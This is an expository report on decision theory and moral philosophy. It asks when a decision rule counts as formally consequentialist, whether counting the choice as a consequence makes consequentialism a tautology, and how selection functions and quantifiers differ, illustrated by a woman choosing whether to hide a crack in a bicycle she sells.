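# Consequentialism as a Property of Decision Rules, and Whether Consequentialist Agents Can Form a Deontological Group

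## Consequentialism, deontology and decision rules

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its usual opponent is deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Decision theory, the formal study of how agents choose, uses the word "consequentialist" more narrowly, to describe decision rules. A decision rule specifies which options an agent may choose in each situation it could face. It is consequentialist if, within any one situation, it allows either both or neither of any two options that lead to the same outcome. But an agent's choice is itself an event, so it can be counted among the consequences, and every rule then seems to qualify. And when several agents with consequentialist rules act together, their joint behaviour may not qualify, which raises the question of whether the group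 has become deontological.

### Options, outcomes, tasks and rules

Suppose Mara needs money by Monday and has three ways of getting it. She can tutor a neighbour's child. She can sell her bicycle and admit that the frame has a crack in it. Or she can sell the bicycle and tell the buyer that the frame is sound. These are her *options*. What an option leads to is its *outcome*, and for now let the outcome be just the sum of money Mara ends up with. The sums depend on how long a lesson the neighbour wants:

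| Option | Long lesson | Short lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor the child | £100 | £40 |
| Sell the bicycle, admit the crack | £60 | £60 |
| Sell the bicycle, hide the crack | £100 | £100 |

Each column of figures is a *task*, a function that assigns to every available option the outcome it would produce. If X is the set of options and R the set of possible outcomes, a task is a function u: X → R. In the long-lesson task, for example, u(tutor) = £100. The task does not reflect what Mara wants. Her *decision rule* describes how she responds to her circumstances. It is a function that takes a task and returns the set of options she may choose.

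If Mara's rule is to take the most money, it returns both tutoring and hiding the crack in the long-lesson task, and only hiding the crack in the short-lesson task. If her rule is to take the most money she can get without lying, it returns tutoring in the long-lesson task and the honest sale in the short-lesson task. If her rule is to accept any sum of at least £60, it returns all three options in the long-lesson task and both ways of selling the bicycle in the short-lesson task. A rule can also disregard the sums, as "Always tutor" does, and still be a function from tasks to sets of options.

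Here "may" expresses possibility, not moral permission. A rule that returns two options models Mara as someone who might take either, and does not specify which is more likely. If she does anything else, the model was wrong. The rule also covers situations that Mara never meets, so one weekend's behaviour reveals little about it. Tutoring in the long-lesson task fits all four of the rules just described.

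The outcome, too, includes only what the description of the situation records. The table lists pounds but not lies, so tutoring and hiding the crack have the same outcome, £100, when the lesson is long, although they are very different acts. An outcome defined this way is called a *tracked outcome*, and anything the description leaves out cannot count as a consequence. Mara's no-lying rule accepts one of these £100 options and rejects the other, so it is not consequentialist relative to this description.

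### Consequentialism as a moral theory

Moral philosophers use the word for a more ambitious claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an entry on attempts to recast rival moral theories in consequentialist form, defines *act-consequentialism* as the view that what ultimately makes an act right is that no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. The definition doesn't specify how to rank outcomes, and different rankings give different theories. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the archetype, ranks them by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned, while ethical egoism ranks them by how good they are for the agent. If Mara is an egoist who cares only about money, she can hide the crack whenever no alternative would earn her more, but if she is a utilitarian, she also has to consider the buyer, who may be riding the bicycle when the frame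 breaks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including that only pleasure is good in itself, that an act is right only if it produces the best outcome, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can accept some and reject others. But every consequentialist must accept the core claim that rightness depends only on consequences, not on the intrinsic nature of the act or anything that happened before it. So on the classic view, a past promise matters only because of how breaking it would affect people now. On its own, the core claim is so permissive that even a silly theory, such as that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, would be consequentialist.

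Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should include anything else. Some add that the ranking must be *agent-neutral*, meaning that it must be the same whether the agent or an onlooker evaluates the outcomes. Others leave this out, partly because they want egoism to count as consequentialist. How much this choice matters becomes clear only when we consider the deontologist's objection.

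### Deontology and the Transplant case

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, deontological theories judge choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about, and the most familiar forms forbid some choices no matter how good the effects. In the standard illustration, called Transplant, five of a surgeon's patients will soon die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, healthy patient has enough organs to save them all. If killing the healthy patient would have no other important effects, such as causing a scandal or frightening patients away from hospitals, an act-consequentialist who counts lives must conclude that the surgeon ought to do it, while a deontologist holds that she must not.

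A consequentialist can try to agree by ranking killings as bad in themselves, and much worse than deaths from disease. The definition of consequentialism allows this. If one killing is worse than five such deaths, leaving the healthy patient alone has the better outcome.

In a modified case, five other surgeons are each about to kill a patient for organs, and this surgeon can stop them only by killing one person herself. Fewer people are killed if she does, so the worse one thinks killing is, the stronger the argument for her to kill. The deontologist still says she must not. On this view, a moral norm requires each agent to obey it, not to maximise obedience to it. A prohibition of this kind is a *constraint*, meaning that it holds even when breaking it would have better results, including fewer acts of the type it forbids.

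That can look perverse, since someone who thinks killing so terrible would seem to have reason to want less of it. One common reply is that the surgeon's aim is *agent-relative*, meaning that it differs from agent to agent. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that there be as few killings as possible", gives the surgeon, a nurse and a passer-by the same thing to bring about, whereas "that I do not kill" gives each of them a different thing. Agent-relative aims are common in ordinary life. Parents have obligations to their own children that strangers do not share, and many people think a parent may save her own child even if two others die as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of consequentializing gives a milder example, in which it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise merely to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, but Abe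 has a responsibility for his own promises that he does not have for other people's. This responsibility is supposed to be a fact that Bert can recognise as well as Abe can, so agent-relativity does not make morality a matter of opinion.

Even an agent-relative aim needs careful wording. If the surgeon's aim were to kill as few people as possible in her lifetime, she would have reason to kill one person today to stop herself from killing five next year. Some deontologists forbid that too. They hold that one must never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent, whether to prevent one's own future killings or other people's.

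Deontologists also care about how a result comes about. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five trapped workmen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes a view on which a bystander may turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man, because turning it only redirects an existing threat. Pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path is a standard example of what deontologists forbid. If the bystander could do either, and outcomes were described only by the number of deaths, turning and pushing would have the same outcome, one dead and five alive, but only turning would be permitted. Mara's no-lying rule likewise permitted one way of earning £100 and forbade another.

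### Theories, motives and patterns of choice

People call at least three sorts of thing consequentialist, and arguments about the word go wrong when they switch between them. A moral theory is a claim about what makes acts right, and it could be true even if nobody ever acted on it. A person has consequentialist motives if she decides by thinking about results. Someone can easily act as a consequentialist theory requires without having consequentialist motives. If she keeps her promises out of habit, without thinking about results, and this happens to produce the best available outcome every time, a utilitarian would have no complaint about any of her acts.

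A decision rule describes only the pattern of an agent's choices. Suppose Mara never hides the crack, however much hiding it would earn her. She might be afraid of discovery, have had a strict upbringing, or hold a considered theory of ethics, and her decision rule could be exactly the same function in each case.

The puzzles about tautology and about groups concern decision rules, for which consequentialism can be defined exactly. This is much harder to do for moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism treats the word as a family-resemblance term for theories close enough to classic utilitarianism in the important respects, and philosophers disagree about which respects those are. Motives are difficult to observe and often mixed, but a decision rule is a function that anyone with a list of the options and possible outcomes can inspect. If each of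 Mara's three options could bring any one of ten sums, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible tasks. To test a rule, one checks each task for two options with the same sum of which the rule returns only one. The rule is consequentialist if and only if no task contains such a pair.

The test is exact, but it omits most of what made the moral theory interesting. It does not require any ranking of outcomes, let alone a defensible one, so a rule of always taking the *least* money passes. A rule can also fail without reflecting a moral scruple. "Always tutor" fails because in the long-lesson task it returns tutoring and leaves out the other £100 option.

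### Where the two questions come from

Cleo Nardo raised both questions in footnotes to the second part of *Game Theory without Argmax*, a two-part post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The forum's topic index, LessWrong's *Game Theory*, dates both parts to 11 November 2023. "Argmax" is the mathematical name for the rule of taking whatever scores highest. Nardo's subject was higher-order game theory, which drops the usual assumption that every agent follows that rule and lets any decision rule take its place. (Nardo's own word for a decision rule is "optimiser".)

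Nardo says in a footnote that people in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the status of moral claims, regularly remark that consequentialism is a tautology, because the decision-maker's choice can count as a consequence of the decision. In Mara's case, the outcomes would then be "£100, by tutoring" and "£100, by lying". No two options would ever share an outcome, so her no-lying rule could not fail the test. Nardo briefly sketches the formal counterpart of this move and concludes that whether an agent is a consequentialist depends heavily on which consequences one tracks.

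The other footnote, a single sentence, follows Nardo's example of two agents who each maximise their own payoff, yet whose joint behaviour follows a rule that fails the same-outcome test. The footnote suggests that there may be something deep here about group-level deontology arising from individual-level consequentialism.

Nardo made both remarks briefly and did not develop either into an argument. The footnote on tautology leaves open when it is legitimate to include the choice in the outcome. In the footnote on groups, Nardo does not explain what group-level deontology would be, and the example behind it shows only a failure of the test. "Always tutor" also fails the test, and a constraint against killing involves much more than failing it.

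The two remarks are also in tension. If counting the choice as a consequence makes every rule consequentialist, then group rules are consequentialist too, and there is no deontological group to explain. Anyone who takes the suggestion about groups seriously therefore needs a reason to hold the record of outcomes fixed when moving from the individuals to the group.

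## A formal definition of a consequentialist decision rule

Mara's decision rule takes a task as its input, and a task is itself a function from options to outcomes, so her rule is a *higher-order function*, meaning a function that takes another function as its input. A familiar example is max, which takes a function u: X → ℝ that assigns a real number to every option in X, and returns the largest of those numbers. Its type, meaning the kinds of input and output it has, is (X → ℝ) → ℝ. The function argmax returns the options that reach the maximum. Several options can tie, so its output is a set, and its type is (X → ℝ) → P(X), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. In Mara's long-lesson task, max returns £100 and argmax returns tutoring and hiding the crack.

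*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) generalises both functions and allows the outcomes to form any set R, such as sums of money or the possible winners of an election. A *selection function*, of type (X → R) → P(X), takes a task and returns a set of options, so it is a decision rule. A *quantifier*, of type (X → R) → P(R), takes a task and returns the set of outcomes that the agent finds acceptable. Argmax is the standard selection function, and max is the standard quantifier if we write its answer as a set with one member. The word "quantifier" comes from logic, where "there is" and "for all" take a property (a function from things to true or false) and return true or false.

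Selection functions are still in use. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) treats them as a basic form of game theory and points out that a model built on them handles all utility functions rather than one. Mara's rule similarly covers every task.

### Why go beyond utility maximisation

Economists usually model an agent by giving each outcome a number, its utility, and assuming the agent applies argmax. Hedges and colleagues wanted something more general, partly because people cannot always compare outcomes. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva et al., 2018) describes an agent who prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either. No utility function represents her directly, because any two numbers are comparable. A decision rule can still describe her by returning every choice that leads to an outcome not known to be worse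 than another achievable one, which here means A or C.

People also settle for options that are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, or follow rules of thumb that don't involve maximising. They can care about their actions as well as the consequences. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work Hedges and colleagues draw on, quotes Adam Smith's remark that we often follow general rules that actions of a particular sort "are to be avoided".

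An economist can often keep the utility function anyway, by adding features of the act to the outcome or by adjusting the utilities until the observed choice ranks highest. Hedges and colleagues accept that this works but object that it represents the agent "as if" she were maximising, even when the description of how she decides makes clear that she is not. The economist must also repeat the adjustment for each new problem, whereas a rule of conduct is supposed to cover all of them.

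We need the extra generality to ask whether a particular agent is a consequentialist. Some utility function will reproduce almost any behaviour, so we could model every agent with argmax and adjust the utilities whenever the fit is poor. But argmax treats options with equal utility alike, so every agent would then be a consequentialist about utility by construction.

### The same-outcome test

Nardo's definition, which the second part of *Game Theory without Argmax* restates in a footnote, puts the same-outcome test in symbols. A decision rule ψ is consequentialist if, for every task u and any two options x and x′,

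u(x) = u(x′) implies that x ∈ ψ(u) exactly when x′ ∈ ψ(u).

This report calls such a rule *formally consequentialist* to avoid confusion with the moral theory. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) had already defined the same property in *Higher-Order Game Theory* under the name "closed".

The test compares options only within a task, so some tasks are more revealing than others. If every option leads to the same outcome, a formally consequentialist rule must return all of them or none. If no two options share an outcome, every rule passes. Mara's short-lesson task offers £40, £60 and £100, so nothing she did in it could show that her rule was not formally consequentialist.

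There is an equivalent definition in terms of quantifiers: a rule is formally consequentialist if and only if there is a quantifier q such that, in every task,

ψ(u) = {x ∈ X : u(x) ∈ q(u)}.

The rule returns exactly those options whose outcomes are acceptable. This definition is equivalent to the same-outcome test. Suppose a rule passes the test, and let q(u) be the set of outcomes of the options it returns. Every returned option has an outcome in q(u). Any option with an outcome in q(u) shares that outcome with a returned option, so by the test the rule must return it too. Conversely, a rule of the displayed form passes the test because, within a task, whether it returns x depends only on u(x).

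### Context-independence

In that formula q still takes the whole task as its input, so which outcomes are acceptable may depend on which options lead to them. A stricter condition rules this out. Write Im(u), the *image* of u, for the set of outcomes that are achievable in the task. A quantifier is *context-independent* if

Im(u) = Im(u′) implies q(u) = q(u′),

and a formally consequentialist rule is context-independent if its quantifier, built from the outcomes of the options it returns, is.

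Suppose a keen buyer appears who will pay £100 for the bicycle, crack or no crack, and that this week a lesson pays £60:

| Option | Long lesson | Keen buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor the child | £100 | £60 |
| Sell the bicycle, admit the crack | £60 | £100 |
| Sell the bicycle, hide the crack | £100 | £100 |

The achievable sums are £60 and £100 in both tasks. If Mara's rule is context-independent, the same sums must be acceptable in both, even though she would have to do different things to earn them.

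Hedges and colleagues prove that a context-independent quantifier q *factors through* the set of achievable outcomes, Im(u). This means that there is a fixed function f such that q(u) = f(Im(u)) for every task u. To prove this, we choose for each non-empty set S of outcomes a task u_S whose achievable outcomes are exactly those in S, and define f(S) as q(u_S). Context-independence guarantees that q gives the same answer for any other task with the same achievable outcomes.

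Choosing a task for every S requires the number of options to be at least the number of possible outcomes, which Hedges and colleagues assume. Mara has only three options. If ten different sums are possible, none of her tasks offers four of them at once, so her rule does not determine f for sets of four or more sums. Without the assumption about the number of options, at least one suitable f still exists, but there may be many.

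Economists would call f a *choice function*. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), a choice function takes a set of alternatives and returns a subset of it, which is non-empty unless the original set was empty. The subset is usually interpreted as the alternatives an agent or a group finds acceptable. Revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers preferences from choices, starts from choice functions. They can describe an agent whose rule is context-independent, but other agents' choices depend on more than which outcomes are achievable.

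### From maximising to satisficing

Rules that maximise a fixed ranking of outcomes are all context-independent, and context-independent rules are all formally consequentialist. Neither statement is true in reverse.

Maximising is the narrowest of the three classes. If Mara prefers more money to less, her rule picks £30 when £10, £20 and £30 are achievable, and £20 when only £10 and £20 are. The ranking of outcomes need not be sensible, but it must stay the same from task to task. This class is the closest to act-consequentialism in moral philosophy, which also ranks outcomes.

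Hedges and colleagues use the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. The options are the wines and the tracked outcomes are their prices. From a menu with wines at £10, £20 and £30 she picks the one at £20, but if the £30 wine has run out she picks the one at £10. She cannot be maximising a fixed ranking of prices, because the first choice would require £20 to rank above £10 and the second would require the reverse. Her rule is still context-independent, because the prices on the menu determine which price is acceptable. If two wines cost £20, she may order either.

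A small change to a rule can make it context-dependent. Hedges and colleagues describe an agent who wants the outcome closest to the average and can calculate that average in two ways. Suppose one task has five options that pay £10, £20, £60, £60 and £60, and another has five that pay £10, £10, £20, £20 and £60. If the agent counts each achievable sum once, the average is £30 in both tasks, so she chooses £20 in both. If she counts every option, the averages are £42 and £24, so she chooses £60 in the first task and £20 in the second. The second method is context-dependent because her choice changes even though the achievable sums are the same. But it never treats two options with the same outcome differently, so it is still formally consequentialist.

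Satisficing relative to a default is also context-dependent. Suppose Mara regards tutoring as her default and will accept anything that pays at least as well. In the long-lesson task only £100 is good enough, so her rule returns tutoring and hiding the crack. With the keen buyer, tutoring pays £60, and the rule returns all three options. The achievable sums haven't changed, but £60 is now acceptable because the default pays £60. Satisficing with a fixed threshold, such as accepting any sum of at least £60, is context-independent. Hedges and colleagues include a rule much like the default version among their context-independent examples. Their rule accepts an outcome if it is close enough to that of an ideal move. By their own definition this rule is context-dependent, because the outcomes it accepts depend on which outcome the ideal move leads to.

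Hedges and colleagues also give an example where the number of routes to an outcome matters. One highway leads to the first of three beaches, two lead to the second and three to the third. A traveller who likes the beaches equally but fears traffic jams chooses the third, and may take any of the highways that go there. If three highways led to the first beach and one to the third, she would choose the first, although she could still reach the same three beaches. So a formally consequentialist rule can depend heavily on how outcomes come about.

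The smallest interesting case, with two options and two possible outcomes, shows how much each condition excludes. There are four tasks, and a rule can return any of four sets of options in each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 decision rules. In two of the tasks both options have the same outcome, so a formally consequentialist rule must return both or neither. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 rules. In the other two tasks both outcomes are achievable, and the tasks differ only in which option leads to which outcome. A context-independent rule must treat the same outcomes as acceptable in both, which leaves 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Only three of these maximise a complete ranking, since either one outcome is better, or the other is, or they tie. Formal consequentialism therefore excludes three-quarters of all rules in this case, but the 64 it allows are far more than the three that maximise.

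### A vote for the winner

A rule can depend on the outcomes, unlike "Always tutor", and still fail the test. *Higher-Order Game Theory* gives an example in which three judges vote for one of two contestants, A or B, and the majority decides. One judge wants only to have voted for the winner, whoever that is. The example is a variant of John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants try to pick the most popular faces.

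The judge's options and outcomes are the same set, {A, B}, and her task is the function from her vote to the winner. A *fixpoint* of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged, which here is a vote for whoever then wins. Her rule returns the fixpoints of the task, or every option if there are none. If the other two judges have split, her vote decides the contest, so A and B are both fixpoints and she may vote for either. If they have both voted for A, the rule returns only a vote for A, even though A wins whichever way she votes. The rule is therefore not formally consequentialist, at least when the tracked outcome is just the winner.

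A utility function could represent this judge. The economist would work out who wins after each of her possible votes, then assign 1 to votes that match the winner and 0 to those that do not. Hedges and colleagues observe that the economist has then solved the judge's problem for her, leaving her only to choose between 1 and 0. They add that a selection function describes this agent better than the corresponding quantifier. Under the quantifier, a win for A is acceptable, but this does not rule out a vote for B, because A would still win.

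### The honest agent

The same difficulty affects an example that matters more for ethics. Sen suggested that we could model someone with scruples by first removing the options she considers impermissible and then maximising over the rest. Hedges and colleagues follow this suggestion for an honest agent. They divide the options X into honest ones, L, and dishonest ones, I, and define a quantifier that accepts the best outcome achievable by honest means:

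φʰ(u) = {the largest sum in u(L)},

where u(L) is the set of sums that the honest options would bring. Hedges and colleagues give this agent only as a quantifier. The selection function that matches their description in words is

εʰ(u) = {x ∈ L : u(x) is the largest sum in u(L)}.

For Mara, L contains tutoring and the honest sale, and I contains hiding the crack. The comparison below uses only the paper's definitions and Mara's original two tasks, but it does not appear in the paper.

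| | Long lesson | Short lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Sums from honest options | £100, £60 | £40, £60 |
| Acceptable sum, by φʰ | £100 | £60 |
| Options that bring the acceptable sum | Tutor; hide the crack | Admit the crack |
| Options returned by εʰ | Tutor | Admit the crack |

In the short-lesson task the two descriptions agree. Hiding the crack would bring £100, but the best honest sum is £60, so £100 is not acceptable and Mara tells the truth. In the long-lesson task the descriptions differ. £100 is acceptable under the quantifier because tutoring brings it, but hiding the crack brings £100 too. If we recover Mara's options from the acceptable outcomes, she may therefore lie to the buyer. Oddly, this lets her lie when lying earns her nothing extra, although she refuses to lie in the short-lesson task, where it would earn her an extra £40.

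The quantifier is context-dependent, so it reflects something about Mara's scruples. If tutoring and the honest sale both paid £60 and hiding the crack paid £100, the achievable sums would be the same as in the long-lesson task, but only £60 would be acceptable. However, no quantifier can separate two options that lead to the same outcome in the same task. A rule can therefore be sensitive to how outcomes come about and still be consequentialist in the formal sense.

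Hedges and colleagues also consider a less scrupulous agent, who stays honest unless a dishonest option pays more than some threshold T. With T = £80, Mara may hide the crack in the long-lesson task, which now describes her correctly because £100 exceeds her threshold. With T = £150, she should be honest in both tasks, but the quantifier again allows the lie.

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* gives the general result behind the example. If we take the outcomes of the options a selection function returns, and then collect every option that leads to one of those outcomes, the resulting set always contains the original options and may contain others. *Higher-Order Game Theory* proves that the two sets are the same in every task exactly when the selection function is closed, meaning formally consequentialist. For any other rule, there is at least one task where the translation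 adds options that the agent would not choose.

One could defend the quantifier as a partial description of how Mara chooses. Hedges and colleagues say that a selection function *attains* a quantifier if every option it returns has an acceptable outcome. The honest selection function attains φʰ, since tutoring brings £100. So does a rule that returns both tutoring and hiding the crack in the long-lesson task and agrees with the honest rule everywhere else. Because both rules attain φʰ, we cannot use it to determine which one Mara follows. This is a problem only if we treat the acceptable outcomes as all there is to know about how she chooses.

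Nardo considers using quantifiers in this way, as a possible definition of an agent, but rejects the definition because it "bakes-in the assumption that all optimisers are consequentialist". If we describe agents only by the outcomes they find acceptable, we assume formal consequentialism before looking at any of their choices, and the model cannot represent Mara's refusal to lie for the same £100. Selection functions can represent it, and they can also describe Nardo's two agents, whose joint behaviour fails the test.

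## How the verdict depends on which consequences are tracked

Mara's no-lying rule fails the same-outcome test only because we have been tracking nothing but money. If she decides to hide the crack, one result of her decision is that she tells a lie. The lie is a physical event, as much a part of the future as the £100, so someone who claims to judge decisions by everything that follows from them has no obvious reason to leave it out. But once we count the act as part of the outcome, no two options share an outcome and no rule can fail the test, which is why consequentialism can look like a tautology.

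An act can count as a consequence of the decision to perform it, because the decision comes first and causes it. Even if we don't count the act, we can count its traces, such as Mara's memory of the sale or the buyer's false belief about the frame. Different acts nearly always leave different traces.

Adding features of the act to the tracked outcome in this way is *redescription*. How much it achieves depends on what exactly we add.

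### Adding the choice to the outcome

Nardo formalises the argument by starting with a decision rule ψ for tasks u: X → R and replacing each outcome u(x) with the pair (x, u(x)), which also records the option. This gives a new task u′, whose outcomes belong to X × R, the set of all pairs of an option and an original outcome. In the long-lesson task, for example, u′(tutor) = (tutor, £100).

Write π_R for the function that keeps the second member of a pair and discards the first. An agent who faces u′ can recover u by applying π_R to every outcome, and can then choose as ψ would. This gives a new rule, which takes any task v: X → X × R and returns

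ψ*(v) = ψ(π_R∘v),

where π_R∘v means "apply v, then π_R". (Nardo writes the rule as ψ(π_R∘−), with a dash to show where the task goes.) Since π_R∘u′ = u, it follows that ψ*(u′) = ψ(u), so the new rule makes the same choices as the old one. Nardo calls the new rule consequentialist.

Checking this claim against the definition gives a more complicated answer, which Nardo's post does not discuss. On tasks of the form u′ the claim is true, because no two options share an outcome and the test has nothing to compare. But a decision rule must handle every function from X to X × R, including those where the recorded option is not the one the agent took. Choose a single option x₀ and let

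v(y) = (x₀, u(y)) for every option y.

Here π_R∘v = u again, so ψ*(v) = ψ(u). Suppose the original rule ψ failed the test on u because u(x) = u(x′) and ψ returned x but not x′. Then v(x) = v(x′) too, and ψ* also returns x but not x′, so ψ* fails the test on v.

In one such task, Mara's earnings go into a ledger that records "tutoring" whatever she did. Tutoring and hiding the crack then have the same tracked outcome, "tutoring, £100", but ψ* still returns only tutoring. ψ* passes the test on all tasks exactly when ψ does. If v(x) = v(x′), the sums of money are equal as well, so a rule ψ that passes the test must treat x and x′ alike. Taken literally, then, Nardo's construction does not make any non-consequentialist rule consequentialist.

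A different rule repairs the argument. Let π_X keep the first member of a pair, and define

χ(v) = {x ∈ X : π_X(v(x)) ∈ ψ(π_R∘v)}.

This rule computes which options ψ would return, then returns every option whose *recorded* act is one of them. Within a task, whether χ returns x depends only on v(x), so χ is formally consequentialist on every task. When the record is accurate, π_X(u′(x)) = x, so χ(u′) = ψ(u). The tautology argument is therefore right if it claims only that, for any decision rule, there is a formally consequentialist rule that makes the same choices whenever the outcome correctly records the act.

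The repaired rule gives strange results when the record is wrong. If the ledger always reads "tutoring", then in the long-lesson task χ returns all three of Mara's options, so it permits her to lie to the buyer, or even to settle for £60 when she could have earned £100. If the ledger always reads "hid the crack", χ returns nothing. An agent who follows χ therefore cares about what goes into the ledger rather than, like Mara, about not lying.

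We can tell these agents apart only if the record can be false. A trace of the act, such as a ledger entry or a memory, can be false, so if the outcome includes a trace, we could in principle discover which rule an agent follows. If the outcome includes the act itself, a false record is a contradiction, and only the accurate tasks remain. The test never compares two options in those tasks, so every rule passes, but only because we have excluded the cases it could have failed.

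### Coarse and fine descriptions

The argument doesn't require recording the whole act. In one fixed situation, a rule returns a set of options. A *description* assigns to each option whatever we choose to record about its result. One description is *finer* than another if it separates every pair of options that the other separates, and perhaps more. For example, "money and the day it arrives" is finer than "money".

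Describing consequences in more detail can make a failing rule pass the test, but it can't make a passing rule fail. Any two options that match under the finer description also match under the coarser one, and a rule that passes under the coarser description already treats those options alike.

Tracking outcomes in less detail can make almost any agent fail the test. Suppose Mara drops her scruples and takes the most money, and we track only whether she ends up with at least £50. In the short-lesson task, the honest sale (£60) and the dishonest one (£100) now have the same tracked outcome, but her rule selects only the dishonest one. She therefore fails the test, although she purely maximises money and nobody would call her a deontologist. A failure shows that the agent responds to something outside the description of outcomes, which may be an ordinary consequence that the observer overlooked.

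The coarsest description that always works labels each option "permitted" if the rule returns it and "forbidden" if it doesn't. Options with the same label get the same verdict by definition. Any other description that works must be at least as fine, because otherwise it would assign the same outcome to a permitted option and a forbidden one. So in a fixed situation, a rule passes exactly when the description contains enough information to determine the verdict.

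The label is useless as an explanation, since it amounts to saying that Mara avoids lying because, if she lied, she would have done something she avoids. We would also have to reassign the label for each task, because her no-lying rule permits tutoring when the lesson is long and forbids it when the lesson is short.

More informative descriptions lie between money alone and a full account of the act. The table describes the long-lesson task in three ways, assuming that a buyer who knows about the crack will have it repaired. Mara's no-lying rule returns only tutoring.

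| Option | Money | Money and safety | Money and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor the child | £100 | £100, nobody at risk | £100, no lie |
| Sell the bicycle, admit the crack | £60 | £60, nobody at risk | £60, no lie |
| Sell the bicycle, hide the crack | £100 | £100, rider at risk | £100, lie |
| Does the rule pass? | No | Yes | Yes |

Descriptions that mention safety separate the options in the same way as descriptions that mention honesty, so we cannot tell from Mara's choice in this task which of the two she cares about. This is a problem because a rider's safety is a consequence by any definition, whereas refusing to lie is typically a deontological concern.

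To tell these two descriptions apart, we need a lie that endangers nobody. Suppose the buyer wants the bicycle only for its wheels and will throw the frame away. Hiding the crack now leads to "£100, nobody at risk", and so does tutoring. If Mara was worried about the rider, she may do either. If she still insists on tutoring, her rule fails the test when we record only the money and the risk, and passes only when we also record the lie. The test can therefore refute a specific claim about which consequences Mara responds to, although it cannot establish whether she is a consequentialist in general.

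### Comprehensive outcomes

Sometimes it is correct to add detail to the outcomes. Hedges and colleagues describe an agent choosing a flight. If she cares only about cost, a list of prices is enough to describe her task, but if she also dislikes changing planes, the outcome should include the number of stops. An observer who tracked only prices and saw her reject one of two £90 flights would learn that the list was inadequate, but would learn nothing about her attitude to duty.

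Hedges and colleagues accept such corrections when the original set of outcomes was misconceived. They also distinguish the legal costs of a crime, which are easy to convert into money, from an agent's objection to the crime itself. A £50 fine would reduce what Mara takes home, but her objection to lying doesn't, so an economist who wants to include the objection has to invent a price for it.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, allowed a much wider range of additions. He argued that people can have preferences about the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that a suitably broad theory of maximising can accommodate them. A *culmination outcome* is the final result alone, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he will not rush to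 take it himself. He would end up in the same chair whether he was led to it or rushed for it, but if he cares about the comprehensive outcome, his refusal to rush may still be maximising.

Another of Sen's examples concerns a guest who won't take the last piece of fruit from a basket but will take one if there are more. We can put a simple version into the notation of tasks. The guest can reach into the left side of the basket, reach into the right side, or leave it alone:

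| Option | One apple | Two apples |
|---|---|---|
| Reach left | Apple | Apple |
| Reach right | Nothing | Apple |
| Leave the basket alone | Nothing | Nothing |

When there is one apple, her rule returns the two options that lead to nothing, and when there are two apples, it returns the two that lead to an apple. It passes the same-outcome test in both tasks, so she is formally consequentialist even if we track only what she gets to eat. But her rule is context-dependent, because the achievable outcomes are the same in both tasks, an apple or nothing, and she finds different ones acceptable. Economists would call her choice *menu-dependent*, since her preference between an apple and nothing seems to change with what else is on offer.

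Now suppose we also record whether an apple was the last one. The outcomes become "an apple, with another left", "nothing" and "the last apple". If she ranks them in that order and always picks the best available, she acts as she did before. Redescribing the outcomes has turned a context-dependent rule into one that maximises a fixed ranking, which is a much larger change than going from failing the same-outcome test to passing it.

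Someone who rules out certain acts and then maximises over the rest will behave "as if" she ranked the forbidden acts at the bottom. But Sen warned that this ranking is "a devised construction and need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". The guest may want the last apple very much and hold back out of politeness. A ranking that places taking the last apple below taking nothing predicts her behaviour correctly but misrepresents what she wants.

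Rankings of this kind are also inconvenient because the economist has to devise a new one for each problem. Hedges and colleagues add that an agent's norms may themselves result from a larger process, such as a game, and the ranking must then change whenever the norms do. A reader can still see the agent's original goal behind the ranking in a simple example, but this becomes difficult when several agents with different goals interact.

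Sen's warning is hard to use as a limit on redescription because it depends on what the agent desires, and a decision rule contains no information about that. Two guests could have identical rules even if one finds it embarrassing to be seen with the last apple and truly prefers to go without, while the other longs for it and restrains herself. We would need to know something besides their choices, perhaps by asking them, to say that the ranking is genuine for the first guest and devised for the second.

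The concept of a comprehensive outcome also doesn't specify how much of the process to include. The process by which a guest picks an apple includes which hand she used and the colour of her shirt. If the outcome includes all of this, no two acts will ever have the same outcome, and we are back to the tautology.

### Recording the whole situation

Any rule passes the same-outcome test if the outcome includes the act, but not every rule is then a maximising one. Suppose the diner who orders the second most expensive wine is offered A at £10, B at £20 and C at £30. She orders B. The restaurant then cuts the price of C to £20, which makes £10 the second-highest price, so she orders A. If the tracked outcome includes both the wine and its price, "A at £10" and "B at £20" were available on both occasions, but she chose B the first time and A the second. No fixed ranking can account for both choices,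 because it would have to place each outcome above the other.

To represent her as a maximiser, we have to record the menu too. If an outcome consists of the whole menu and the wine she ordered from it, no outcome appears in two different tasks. We can then assign a utility of 1 to each pair of a menu and a wine that her rule would return from it, and 0 to every other pair. She maximises this utility function, and we can construct one in the same way for any agent whose rule always returns at least one option.

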